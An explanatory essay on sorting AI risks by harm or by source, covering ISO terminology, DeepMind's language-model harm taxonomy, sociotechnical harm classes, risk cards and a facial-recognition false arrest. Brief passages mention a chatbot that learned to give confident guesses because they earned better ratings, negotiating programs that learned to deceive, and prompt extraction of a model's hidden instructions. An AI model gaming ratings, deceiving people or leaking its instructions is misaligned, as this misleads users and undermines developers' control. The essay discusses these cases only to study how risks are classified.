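# Sorting AI Risks by Harm or by Source

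## Sorting AI risks by harm and by source: the basic terms

An AI risk taxonomy classifies the ways artificial intelligence might do damage. Researchers, companies, regulators and standards bodies have published dozens of these taxonomies, which they use to decide what to test for, what to report and what to forbid.

Most sort on one of two principles. In a harm-centered taxonomy the categories are kinds of damage, or kinds of people who suffer it: physical injury, discrimination, loss of privacy. In a source-centered taxonomy they are causes: malicious users, defects in a model, competition between developers. (Researchers at MIT who collected 74 published frameworks organised the contents twice, once by cause and once by domain, as Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*.)

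Sorting AI risks by harm groups them differently than sorting them by source. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice because it learned from bad data, and the patient falls ill. If we sort by harm, this case belongs with a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, since both involve physical harm. If we sort by source, it belongs with a hiring program that learned a prejudice from old personnel files, since both systems learned from bad data.

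### From source to harm

Safety engineers already had terms for causes and damage before these were applied to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines the core ones. *Harm* is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether an event occurs that can cause the harm, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

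The guide has no separate term for what causes the hazard, but ISO's general risk vocabulary does. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), an unaltered national edition of that vocabulary, defines a *risk source* as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk".

The terms form a chain that starts with a risk source, such as a malicious user, a model's goals, or competition between developers. The source can lead to a hazard, which is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Harm is the resulting damage to a person, a group, society or the environment. A *pathway* is the whole sequence of steps from source to harm.

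Authors disagree about where in this chain the word "hazard" belongs. IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, counts delayed, inappropriate or erroneous information as a hazard in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The consultancy Johner Institute argues instead, in its article *Hazard and hazardous situation*, that wrong information is only a step on the way to the hazard, because it harms nobody directly. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, treat "hazard" and "risk source" as essentially one concept, while Golpayegani and colleagues make a hazard one type of risk source. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI hazards" for potential dangers and "AI incidents" for cases where the harm is actual.

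These differences are mostly in labelling, but they matter to anyone who reads taxonomies, because a list of "AI hazards" may be a list of causes, dangerous outputs or near misses. The order of sources and harms is clearer. Gipiškis and colleagues describe risk sources as "causally upstream of harms", and the hazard is easiest to treat as something between the two.

Definitions of harm also vary, so two people who both sort risks by harm can produce different lists. A draft European standard of May 2026, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, adopts the ISO/IEC definition of a hazard but extends harm to include interference with fundamental rights. Covert surveillance can therefore count as harm even if the person being watched never learns of it. Damage to property or the environment counts only where it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. IMDRF extends harm to include a "reduction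 of effectiveness". Under this definition, software that introduces unwanted bias into a medical decision has done harm whether or not a patient suffers directly.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a doctor prescribes methotrexate to a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease for which the drug is taken once a week. The patient loses the leaflet and asks a chatbot how often to take it, and the chatbot answers once a day. Following that answer would multiply the weekly dose by seven, and an overdose of methotrexate can shut down the bone marrow and kill the patient.

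The harm is the poisoning, and the hazard is the wrong answer on the screen. For the source, suppose the model's training data included cancer protocols, some of which do call for methotrexate on several consecutive days, and the model blended the two schedules.

The size of the risk depends on what happens between the source and the harm. Exposure depends on how many methotrexate patients ask the chatbot the question. The event that can cause the harm is a patient acting on the answer. Someone may still have a chance to prevent the harm. For example, a pharmacist may wonder why a month's supply ran out in under a week. Some software removes those chances. IMDRF singles out programs that control the delivery of a substance to a patient with no user in between.

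The same poisoning could have other sources. A saboteur with access to the chatbot's instructions could add a line that makes it present weekly drugs as daily ones. The developer could have trained the model on users' ratings, which taught it to guess because confident answers scored better than "ask your pharmacist". Or the company's testers could have found the dosing errors, but its managers released the chatbot anyway because a rival was about to launch, while the rival's managers were reasoning the same way about this company.

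Writers on AI risk have names for these sources:

- *Misuse*: a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as the saboteur does.
- *Misalignment*: an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend, such as high ratings in place of correct answers.
- *Accident*: harm comes from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as with the blended schedules. Some schemes include misalignment here and some do not.
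- *Structural risk*: harm arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault, as in the race to release.

Product-safety standards use "misuse" more loosely. The ISO/IEC guide defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A patient who asks a recipe chatbot about methotrexate would be misusing it in this sense, even if they meant no harm.

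The harm can also vary while the source, blended training data, stays the same. The model may make the reverse error, so that a cancer patient takes too little of the drug and the tumour grows. A clinic that lets the model order its stock may buy seven times the methotrexate it needs and lose money. If the errors are more common in languages that were scarce in the training data, the injuries fall mainly on immigrants, and the harm is discrimination as well as poisoning. If the pharmacist catches the mistake, nobody is harmed.

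The relationship between sources and harms is therefore many-to-many. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) describes hazards, hazardous situations and harms this way, and the ISO vocabulary likewise allows an event to have several causes and several consequences. Changing the headings is therefore not enough to turn a list of harms into a list of sources. "Poisoning" would have to be split among at least four sources, and "flawed training data" among injury, financial loss and discrimination.

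### Two questions

Sorting AI risks by harm groups them by who is hurt and how, while sorting them by source groups them by what would have to change to prevent them.

The first question comes naturally to victims and to the regulators, courts and insurers who act for them or pay them. Often the harm is all they can see. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. It lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports. The European Union's AI Act, whose wording the draft on iTeh Standards reproduces, similarly defines a "serious incident" as an event that led, directly or indirectly, to results such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the arthritis patient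 dies, the company can recognise a serious incident before it knows whether the cause was a saboteur or the training data.

Developers and safety engineers have to ask the second question because the fix depends on the answer. Retraining on cleaner data would fix the blended schedules but wouldn't stop the saboteur. The company stops the saboteur by restricting who can edit the chatbot's instructions. Neither measure affects the race to release. A company that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so the remedy is probably a rule that binds both companies.

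This is the main argument for sorting by source, and it is a good one, but it has limits. The ISO/IEC guide ranks safety measures in a fixed order, starting with a design without the hazard, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It uses this order because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A safe design for the chatbot might let it display the official leaflet but not compose a dose of its own. A guard might be a filter that blocks any daily schedule for a weekly drug, and the information might be a line advising the patient to check with a pharmacist. The filter works whatever made the answer wrong, unless the saboteur can switch it off too. After a methotrexate overdose, doctors can treat the patient with folinic acid without knowing anything about language models. The ISO vocabulary includes "changing the consequences" among the ways to treat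 a risk, alongside removing its source. So prevention does not always require diagnosing the source, and a list of harms can also guide it.

Engineers also consider the first question. The ISO/IEC procedure for reducing risk starts with a product's likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and gets to the hazards two steps later. Which question people ask tends to depend on their jobs.

### What makes a classification good

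Whatever principle it uses, a classification of AI risks has to meet some standards that apply to any classification. Its categories should cover every case without overlapping, so that each case fits exactly one. Different people should also be able to apply the categories in the same way.

Source-centered lists have trouble with the first test because one case can have several causes. The poisoning had two sources, since blended training data made the chatbot's answer wrong and the rush to release let the answer reach a patient. The makers of a list can add a rule, such as filing each case under its earliest cause, or they can allow several labels per case and accept that the percentages will add up to more than 100. Harm-centered lists have the same trouble when one event hurts people in several ways.

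Any classification can cover every risk by adding a category called "other", so coverage is an informative test only if that category stays small.

How much overlaps or gaps between categories matter depends on how the categories are used. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their catalog overlap and that the catalog is not exhaustive. They offer it as a checklist for safety engineers, not as a taxonomy. A repeated item in a checklist wastes a little of an engineer's time, but a missing item may be much more serious. Overlap is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to count incidents and compare one year with the next.

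The third test is one that people can measure. Two reviewers sort the same cases without consulting each other, and someone counts how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters a list in which one category is very common, so researchers often use a corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they sort 100 incidents into "deliberate" and "not deliberate", agree on 90, and each put 90 into "not deliberate". Then *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

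Sources are probably harder to agree on than harms, at least early in an investigation. An outsider can see that a patient was poisoned, but the AI's wrong answer looks the same whether it came from sabotage or bad data. The difference is smaller for vaguer harms, such as a loss of public trust.

A *mixed category* is a category defined by cause in a list otherwise defined by harm, or the reverse. For example, a list might have four headings: physical injury, financial loss, discrimination and malicious use. The first three are harms and the fourth is a cause. A person injured by sabotage belongs under both "physical injury" and "malicious use". Some reviewers will file the case under the first heading and others under the second, so anyone who uses the list to count injuries may miss some.

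People have sensible reasons for mixing harms and sources. The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the standards body IEC, allows a hazard to be named for either its origin or the expected harm, and its examples include both "toxic hazard" and "drowning hazard". People who plan against sabotage also want all such risks listed together, whatever the damage. A priority rule can remove the overlap by putting every deliberate attack under "malicious use" and everything else under the harm headings. But "physical injury" then covers only injuries that nobody intended, and readers can't tell that from the heading alone.

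## DeepMind's taxonomy of language model harms

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. About a year before ChatGPT came out, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks from such programs into six areas. Most of its 23 authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

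The DeepMind researchers collected the risks between autumn 2020 and summer 2021 from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, from news reports and civil society groups, and from their own experience. The models they describe, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, are long out of date, but researchers still use the taxonomy's six areas of risk. A group at MIT later built its own scheme on them but had to add a category for dangers such as loss of control.

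### Six areas and 21 risks

For each area, the authors give a mechanism (how the risks arise) and the types of harm that may follow:

| Area | Risks | Mechanism | Types of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some social groups | The model accurately reflects natural speech, including the unjust and toxic speech in its training data | Offence, material harm, unjust portrayal or treatment of marginalised groups |
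| II. Information Hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information | The model produces private or safety-critical information that its training data contain or imply | Privacy violations, safety risks |
| III. Misinformation Harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Deception, material harm, unethical acts, distrust of shared information |
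| IV. Malicious Uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and impersonation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | Damage to public debate, fraud and other crimes, malicious code |
| V. Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust to get private information; stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnicity | The application engages the user in conversation | Unsafe use, psychological harm, privacy violations, discriminatory associations |
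| VI. Automation, Access and Environmental Harms | Environmental damage from running models; inequality and worse jobs; weaker creative economies; unequal access to benefits | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Inequality, loss of good and safe jobs, environmental damage |

Weidinger and colleagues also marked eleven of the risks as "observed" and the other ten as "anticipated". All four discrimination risks had been observed, while all four malicious uses were still anticipated.

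### Leaked private data

To illustrate the risk of leaking private information, Weidinger and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot for the address and phone number of a particular Facebook employee and gets her home address. The source of the leak is the training data, which contains personal details that someone posted or leaked online, often through no fault of the person concerned. The model has memorised some of these details.

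The paper cites an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They estimated that at least 0.1 percent of the samples consisted of passages copied word for word from the training data, and some of these identified real people. The model produced these passages without being tricked into it. Larger models memorise more of their training data.

When a language model reveals someone's address, the hazard is the address on the screen and the harm is what follows from it. Weidinger and colleagues compare this harm to doxing, the publication of someone's private details, often to humiliate or threaten them. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda had already given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit.

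A developer can remove personal details from the training data, or train with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Either may be impractical when the data is text scraped from the whole web. The developer can also restrict who uses the model and for what.

The next risk on the list, correctly inferring private information, can look the same to the victim as a leak. A model might work out someone's religion, income or sexual orientation from what they write, using patterns it learned from other people's data. Deleting the victim's records from the training data wouldn't help, because they may never have been there. Developers would have to stop the model from making certain inferences. This is why Weidinger and colleagues list leaking and inferring separately. The harm is a loss of privacy in both cases, so the two entries differ by source.

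### How closely the areas follow harm

Losses of privacy also appear in two other areas. Illegitimate surveillance is under Malicious Uses, and a chatbot that gets trusting users to reveal secrets is under Human-Computer Interaction Harms. Someone looking for every privacy risk therefore has to read three of the six areas, whereas a list sorted strictly by harm would put those risks together.

The discrimination area comes closest to a strict sort by harm, since its heading describes what happens to people and its entries mostly identify who is affected. One of its examples is a test in which GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 percent of cases. But "toxic language" is an output and therefore a hazard, while the harm is the distress or violence it causes.

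Information Hazards and Misinformation Harms differ in whether the output is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard" for risks that come from spreading true information. Misinformation arises because a sentence can be likely without being true. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may then assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even though that claim was not in its training data.

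Sorting by truth can put the same harm in two places. In one of the authors' examples, a model gives an accurate answer to a user who asks about ways to die by suicide. In another, medical practitioners testing a chatbot built on GPT-3 asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied that they should. The accurate answer is under Information Hazards and the bad advice is under Misinformation Harms, but the harm to be feared is the same death. (The methotrexate poisoning would also come under Misinformation Harms, since the dose was wrong.)

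Malicious Uses is a clear case of a mixed category, because the user's intent defines it. A false news story is misinformation if the model makes it up by mistake, but a malicious use if someone asks for it in order to mislead voters. The taxonomy is inconsistent about this boundary. It places an invented example of inferring private information under Information Hazards, even though the user in the example wants to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass a politician.

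The taxonomy defines Human-Computer Interaction Harms by their setting, a conversation between the user and the system. This category was fairly narrow in 2021, when most customer-service bots and voice assistants did not run on language models. Now that people usually use language models through chatbots, it could include nearly any harm to a user.

The sixth area lists harms such as inequality and environmental damage, but its stated mechanism covers only some of them. Unequal benefits can explain inequality but not carbon emissions, which come from the energy that the models use.

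Two of the six areas are defined mostly by harm, two by whether the output is true, one by intent and one by setting. "Harm-centered" is still a fair label for the taxonomy, because it describes every risk by the damage it does, and only Malicious Uses is named after a source. The overlaps between areas would make it harder to count incidents, but the taxonomy was meant to broaden the debate and guide the work of reducing the risks.

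### Points of origin

After describing the 21 risks, Weidinger and colleagues go through them again by "point of origin", the stage at which a risk arises. They discuss six:

- the choice of training data
- the robustness of the model
- the model's formal structure and training process
- the computing cost of training and running it
- intentional use
- access to the applications that people build on it

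This is a small source-centered taxonomy inside a harm-centered one, and its sources do not correspond one to one with the harms. Discrimination and information hazards both begin largely in the training data, so careful filtering can reduce them. Leaks happen because the data contains private details and because the model is not robust enough to avoid revealing them. Human-Computer Interaction Harms are missing from this overview, although the authors elsewhere trace them partly to training objectives and product design.

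The authors warn that the origin of a risk is an imperfect guide to reducing it. Most risks have several possible remedies, and one further downstream may be easier to apply. For example, checking a model's answers for home addresses may be more practical than removing every address from a copy of the web.

This seems to conflict with what they write about leaks and inferences, where they insist on "first identifying the source" of the risk. Both points can be right if only upstream remedies, such as deleting records, depend on knowing the source. A filter on the answers works either way, as it did for the methotrexate chatbot. (Google DeepMind researchers later argued that the categories themselves should follow the mitigations.)

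Remedies can also cause new harms. Tools that detect toxic language are more likely to wrongly flag text by marginalised groups, so a filter against one risk in the discrimination area can create another there. A team that works through the list one entry at a time could miss this. The authors therefore want developers to plan remedies for different risks together, but they don't expect developers to manage alone. A product designer can decide not to give an assistant a submissive female persona, but misinformation also depends on the society in which people use the model, so reducing it takes policymakers and civil society as well.

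### What the authors left out and what the sorting hides

Weidinger and colleagues explicitly exclude risks that depend on capabilities several years in the future or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also leave out most harms of training, such as poor working conditions for data labelers and damage done in hardware supply chains, and mention the energy use of training only briefly. Their taxonomy doesn't cover models that combine language with images or robotics, or risks tied to specific applications.

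Sorting by harm does not require any of these exclusions. Human extinction and the exploitation of data workers are both harms, so a harm-centered list can include them. DeepMind left catastrophes out on purpose, so their absence does not show that sorting by harm makes people overlook them. A harm-centered list can also include harms that have not happened yet, as this one does with its ten anticipated risks.

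Sorting by harm makes it hard to see a source that could lead to many different harms. The taxonomy's section on Human-Computer Interaction Harms describes an experiment in which Lewis and colleagues trained two programs to negotiate with each other. The programs learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. This is an example of misalignment, but the section uses it to show that a chatbot might learn to manipulate people, for instance into giving up private information. That is a sensible place for it in a list of harms, but the same tendency could also lead to fraud or hidden errors, and a reader worried about deceptive models will find no heading for them.

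Competition between developers isn't one of the taxonomy's 21 risks, though it could make almost any of them more likely.

### The 2022 and 2023 papers

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) presented a 16-page version of the taxonomy, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. According to the abstract, it still covers 21 risks in six areas. The first area is now "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and the last is "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms".

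The distinction between observed and anticipated risks matters more in this version. For observed risks, the paper discusses the causal mechanism, the evidence and ways to reduce the risk. For anticipated risks, it extrapolates from assessments of other language technologies, so the mechanisms it describes are partly forecasts. The labels also go out of date. For example, people turning to a chatbot for therapy was still an anticipated risk in 2021.

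In the next paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues propose three layers of evaluation for such risks. *Capability* evaluation tests the system by itself. *Human interaction* evaluation studies what happens when people use it. *Systemic impact* evaluation looks at the effects on society, the economy and the environment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), summarising the framework, gives political polarisation as an example of an effect that may emerge only at scale.

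A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of methotrexate could be evaluated in three ways. A capability test would count its errors on a thousand dosing questions. A study of human interaction would test whether patients believe the answers and act on them. A study of systemic impact might check whether poisonings rise across a country, or whether patients stop trusting medical information in general.

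The 2021 report already contained a good argument for the second layer. A model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people learn to rely on it and stop checking. A capability test alone would rank the more accurate model as safer.

The layers supplement the six areas, since an evaluator can study a risk from any area at all three layers. They roughly follow the pathway from source to harm. This makes up for an inconsistency in the original list, which mixes things a model produces, such as "toxic language", with effects on society that appear years later, such as "increasing inequality".

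### Ethics papers and safety papers

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how far lists like this one reach. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared research on AI ethics, which is largely about fairness, accountability and present harms, with research on AI safety, which is largely about making systems robust and keeping them under control. Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy.

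They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and other organisations, and some individual researchers. For the ethics papers they reused the six areas and their mechanisms and divided them into 60 narrower categories. For the safety papers they used a separate list of 56 categories under eight headings (eight in the table, but seven in the text). One author read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three of the narrower categories.

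The safety list is mainly source-centered. Most of its headings name a fault in a system or a condition in which it fails, such as "unsafe exploration", "lack of monitoring" or "non-stationary distributions" (environments that change after training).

The published counts for the ethics list add up to 4,140 labels. About half, 2,028, are in the discrimination area, and only 33 are in Malicious Uses. The sixth area has 803, but only 97 concern work or the environment. Another 692 concern opaque systems or weak governance, including gaps in liability and corporate influence over regulation. These are mostly sources of harm. A gap in liability causes harm indirectly by making developers less careful, and it leaves victims without a remedy. Evidently, the ethics researchers raised many structural causes, and none of the other five areas suited them better.

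The study is weak evidence that a harm-centered list cannot cover safety research, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh decided in advance to give each field its own list. They also annotated the papers a second time using both lists together. Among the 95 percent of papers that hardly engaged with the other field's ideas, 28 percent of the categories assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17 percent of those assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list. So the two lists overlap a good deal, though the exact figures are less certain because no second person annotated the papers independently.

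### Deskilling and addiction

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for harms that developers and technical researchers neglect. They focused on addiction to chatbots and on deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to AI.

They first searched for keywords in the model documentation that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, published between 2022 and 2025. They then checked by hand that the words had the relevant meaning. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start. Cyberattacks and weapons got more attention in the last two years of the period. Deskilling and addiction got very little.

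They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading machine learning and language technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with safety and 10 with cognitive or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. There were too many papers to check by hand, and the search terms for deskilling were only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". Shen and Tamkin's study of how AI affects skill formation, which Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves cite, has none of these terms in its title. But the search would have to miss many papers to change the overall result.

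Evidence for these harms is growing but uneven. Shen and Tamkin studied 52 novice programmers and found that those with AI help understood the code less well. Another study followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. It is hard to tell from this whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people used it more. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that much of the research relies on self-reports or on narrow groups, such as users of one companionship app.

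Neither harm has its own entry among the 21 risks, although the 2021 report comes close to both. It discusses overreliance, but mainly because people may act on bad answers. It also briefly mentions addictive applications and says that some jobs created by automation may offer little chance to develop skills. Sorting by harm can't explain the omission, since losing a skill harms the person who loses it.

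An extra entry would not necessarily cover much research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included "deskilling and over-automation" and emotional dependency on AI in their ethics list, but they used the first label 9 times and the second 17 times.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perception: legal obligations, commercial incentives, the appeal of easy problems, industry's influence over academic research, and how easily people can identify a harm. The last is probably the most relevant to taxonomies. A reviewer can spot an insult in a single chatbot answer, but researchers would have to test the same people over months, with and without the chatbot, to learn whether users are losing the ability to write or program.

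## Sociotechnical harms: sorting by who is hurt and how

A sociotechnical harm arises from a technical system and its social setting together. A face-recognition match, for instance, can lead to someone being jailed only if the police act on it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy of such harms that is closer to a pure sort by harm than DeepMind's six areas are. The taxonomy has no main class for malicious use, and none that depends on whether a model's output is true.

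Most of the authors worked at Google. They wanted to know how computing researchers describe harm, so they drew their categories from the literature. A database search for terms such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm" found 85 articles. The team found 125 more by following citations and searching other organisations' publications, then excluded 38 that were unsuitable or unavailable in full. Two researchers noted every harm in the remaining 172 articles, and the team merged overlapping terms until it had five classes.

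| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces beliefs that rank some social groups below others | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups | Software wrongly denies mortgages to people of colour |
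| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition makes about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's safety, privacy or sense of control | A controlling ex-partner follows a woman through her car's app |
| Social system | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment on a large scale | Trading algorithms set off a "flash crash" |

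The first three classes were already standard terms in research on fairness. The other two, interpersonal harms and social system harms, cover most of what was left. They contain 134 of the 169 codes that the researchers assigned to the five classes, so they are much looser groupings than the first three.

Even this scheme doesn't sort purely by harm. "Quality-of-service" describes a fault in the system, and the harm is what the fault does to people, such as making them change how they speak. One class can also lead to another, since a demeaning belief about a group may shape a decision about who gets a loan.

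### Starting from the people affected

Shelby and colleagues define harms as the adverse experiences people have once a system is in use. They contrast their approach with lists of system failures, one of which sorts problems into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Such lists help engineers work out how a product might fail but are less useful for anticipating who will get hurt. Those people often belong to groups with little power, and some never use the system.

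The taxonomy covers harm at three levels: individuals, communities and whole social systems. These levels don't correspond exactly to the five classes. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms affect individuals as members of a group. A woman who can't get a mortgage because of her race loses the chance to buy a house, and her case is part of a pattern that affects other people like her. Interpersonal harms mostly concern individuals and those around them. Social system harms build up over many uses, and people may feel them only indirectly, with no single incident to point to.

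The same output can therefore appear at two levels. An image search for "thug" that shows mostly Black men is a representational harm because it stereotypes them. Shelby and colleagues use it as an example of cultural harm, a type of social system harm, because the damage spreads to Black families and communities.

Because this approach focuses on groups, its definition of allocative harm doesn't strictly cover applicants whom a bank's software rejects at random, even though they lose as much as victims of discrimination do. The method is also limited because a review of academic papers starts from what researchers have written about affected people rather than from the people themselves. The authors acknowledge that their sources are mostly in English, lean towards Western views, and leave out a good deal of advocacy by the communities concerned.

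### Nine types of harm for the general public

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is based mainly on incidents and controversies collected in the public AIAAIC Repository. The repository held about 1,500 entries at the time and now has more than 2,200, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. More than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, worked on the taxonomy and also consulted earlier taxonomies and human rights charters.

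They arrived at nine types of harm:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These categories contain 69 specific harms, including addiction and the loss of critical thinking, neither of which has its own entry in DeepMind's list. One incident can involve several harms. Annotators mark each harm as "actual" if public reports state it happened, or "potential" if the reports suggest it is reasonably likely.

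Abercrombie and colleagues left causes out on purpose because they wanted a list that the general public could use and that did not depend on any particular technology. They suggest adding causes later, but warn that this would take more analysis and interpretation.

When the paper came out, the volunteers had not yet tested the taxonomy on anyone outside their group, so it was still unclear whether the public could use it. The volunteers themselves made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in early 2024 and revised definitions wherever they disagreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two annotators.

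### Risk cards

A list of 69 harms is too general for a company that wants to know which ones matter for its product. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short standard form, called a risk card, for each risk from a language model. The card lists who is at risk, what kind of harm they face and what has to happen for it to occur. It also includes a sample prompt and output.

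The people at risk fall into five groups: companies that provide a model, developers, readers of the text, publishers of the text, and outsiders whom the text describes. Outsiders are especially vulnerable because they may not know that the text exists. The cards sort harms into the five classes from Shelby and colleagues and add legal harm, which covers output that is illegal to produce or possess in some countries.

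The card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack and legal harm to the publisher. The publisher is at risk only after publishing the text without disavowing it, whereas the other two harms need no further step. Another card covers "prompt extraction", in which a user gets a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. For this to cause harm, an outsider has to obtain the instructions, recognise that they are genuine and then act on them.

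These conditions describe the pathway from hazard to harm. A company can use them to see that false claims are a serious risk in a tool for political information but a small one in a tool for writing fiction. The card does not cover why the model produces hate speech.

Placing a risk in a class still takes judgement. Hate speech is classified under stereotyping on its card, but under demeaning social groups in the paper's explanation of that card.

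### One false arrest

In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. He says the detective relied only on a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is now suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

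Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest under political and civic harms, which belong to the social system class. This makes sense if the concern is how such arrests affect civil liberties in general, though it is a surprising place for a harm to one person. They also mention wrongful arrest under representational harms, as a possible result of systems that classify people without letting them identify themselves.

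A false arrest can cause other harms, possibly in all five classes. Distress and a damaged reputation would be interpersonal harms, and a lost job might be an allocative one. If the software makes more false matches for some groups than for others, that is also a quality-of-service harm, although that class mainly describes people who use a system themselves.

The list from Abercrombie and colleagues is more direct, with an entry for "loss of right to liberty and security" that specifically covers illegal or arbitrary arrest, and a separate entry for the loss of due process. An annotator could add trauma or lost earnings if reports mentioned them. Risk cards are for language models, but their form would be easy to adapt. In this case, the person at risk is an outsider, and the harm requires an officer to run a search, accept the wrong match and make an arrest without other evidence.

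A regulator could use the liberty entry to count false arrests across all police forces and software vendors, and might notice a rise before anyone had explained it. If annotators often recorded discrimination too, the regulator would have a reason to ask vendors for error rates by race and sex. The entry identifies the right at stake for a court, but not who violated it. The arrested person gets a checklist of losses to claim for, including easily forgotten ones such as harm to their reputation.

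### Three causes, one entry

The same entry could have at least three quite different causes:

- The developers trained the software on too few faces from the suspect's ethnic group.
- The software returned a list of weak candidates, and a careless officer treated the first as proof.
- An officer wanted to arrest a particular activist and used a poor match as a pretext.

All three cases count as "loss of right to liberty and security", but they need different remedies, as the causes of the methotrexate poisoning did. A rule that requires other evidence before an arrest would help in the first two cases, but perhaps less in the third, where the officer might invent the evidence. Someone who has only the harm entry can't tell which remedy would work.

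One reply is that the arrested person needs redress whatever the cause. The Kentucky case partly supports this. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss it, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This reasoning applies whether the software learned from biased data or the photograph was blurred. The judge also found that, at this stage, the detective does not have qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits. So the court had to consider what the detective allegedly did, but not why the software was wrong. Compensating people without any inquiry into causes would require a different scheme, such as a fund that pays everyone whom the police wrongly arrest after a false match.

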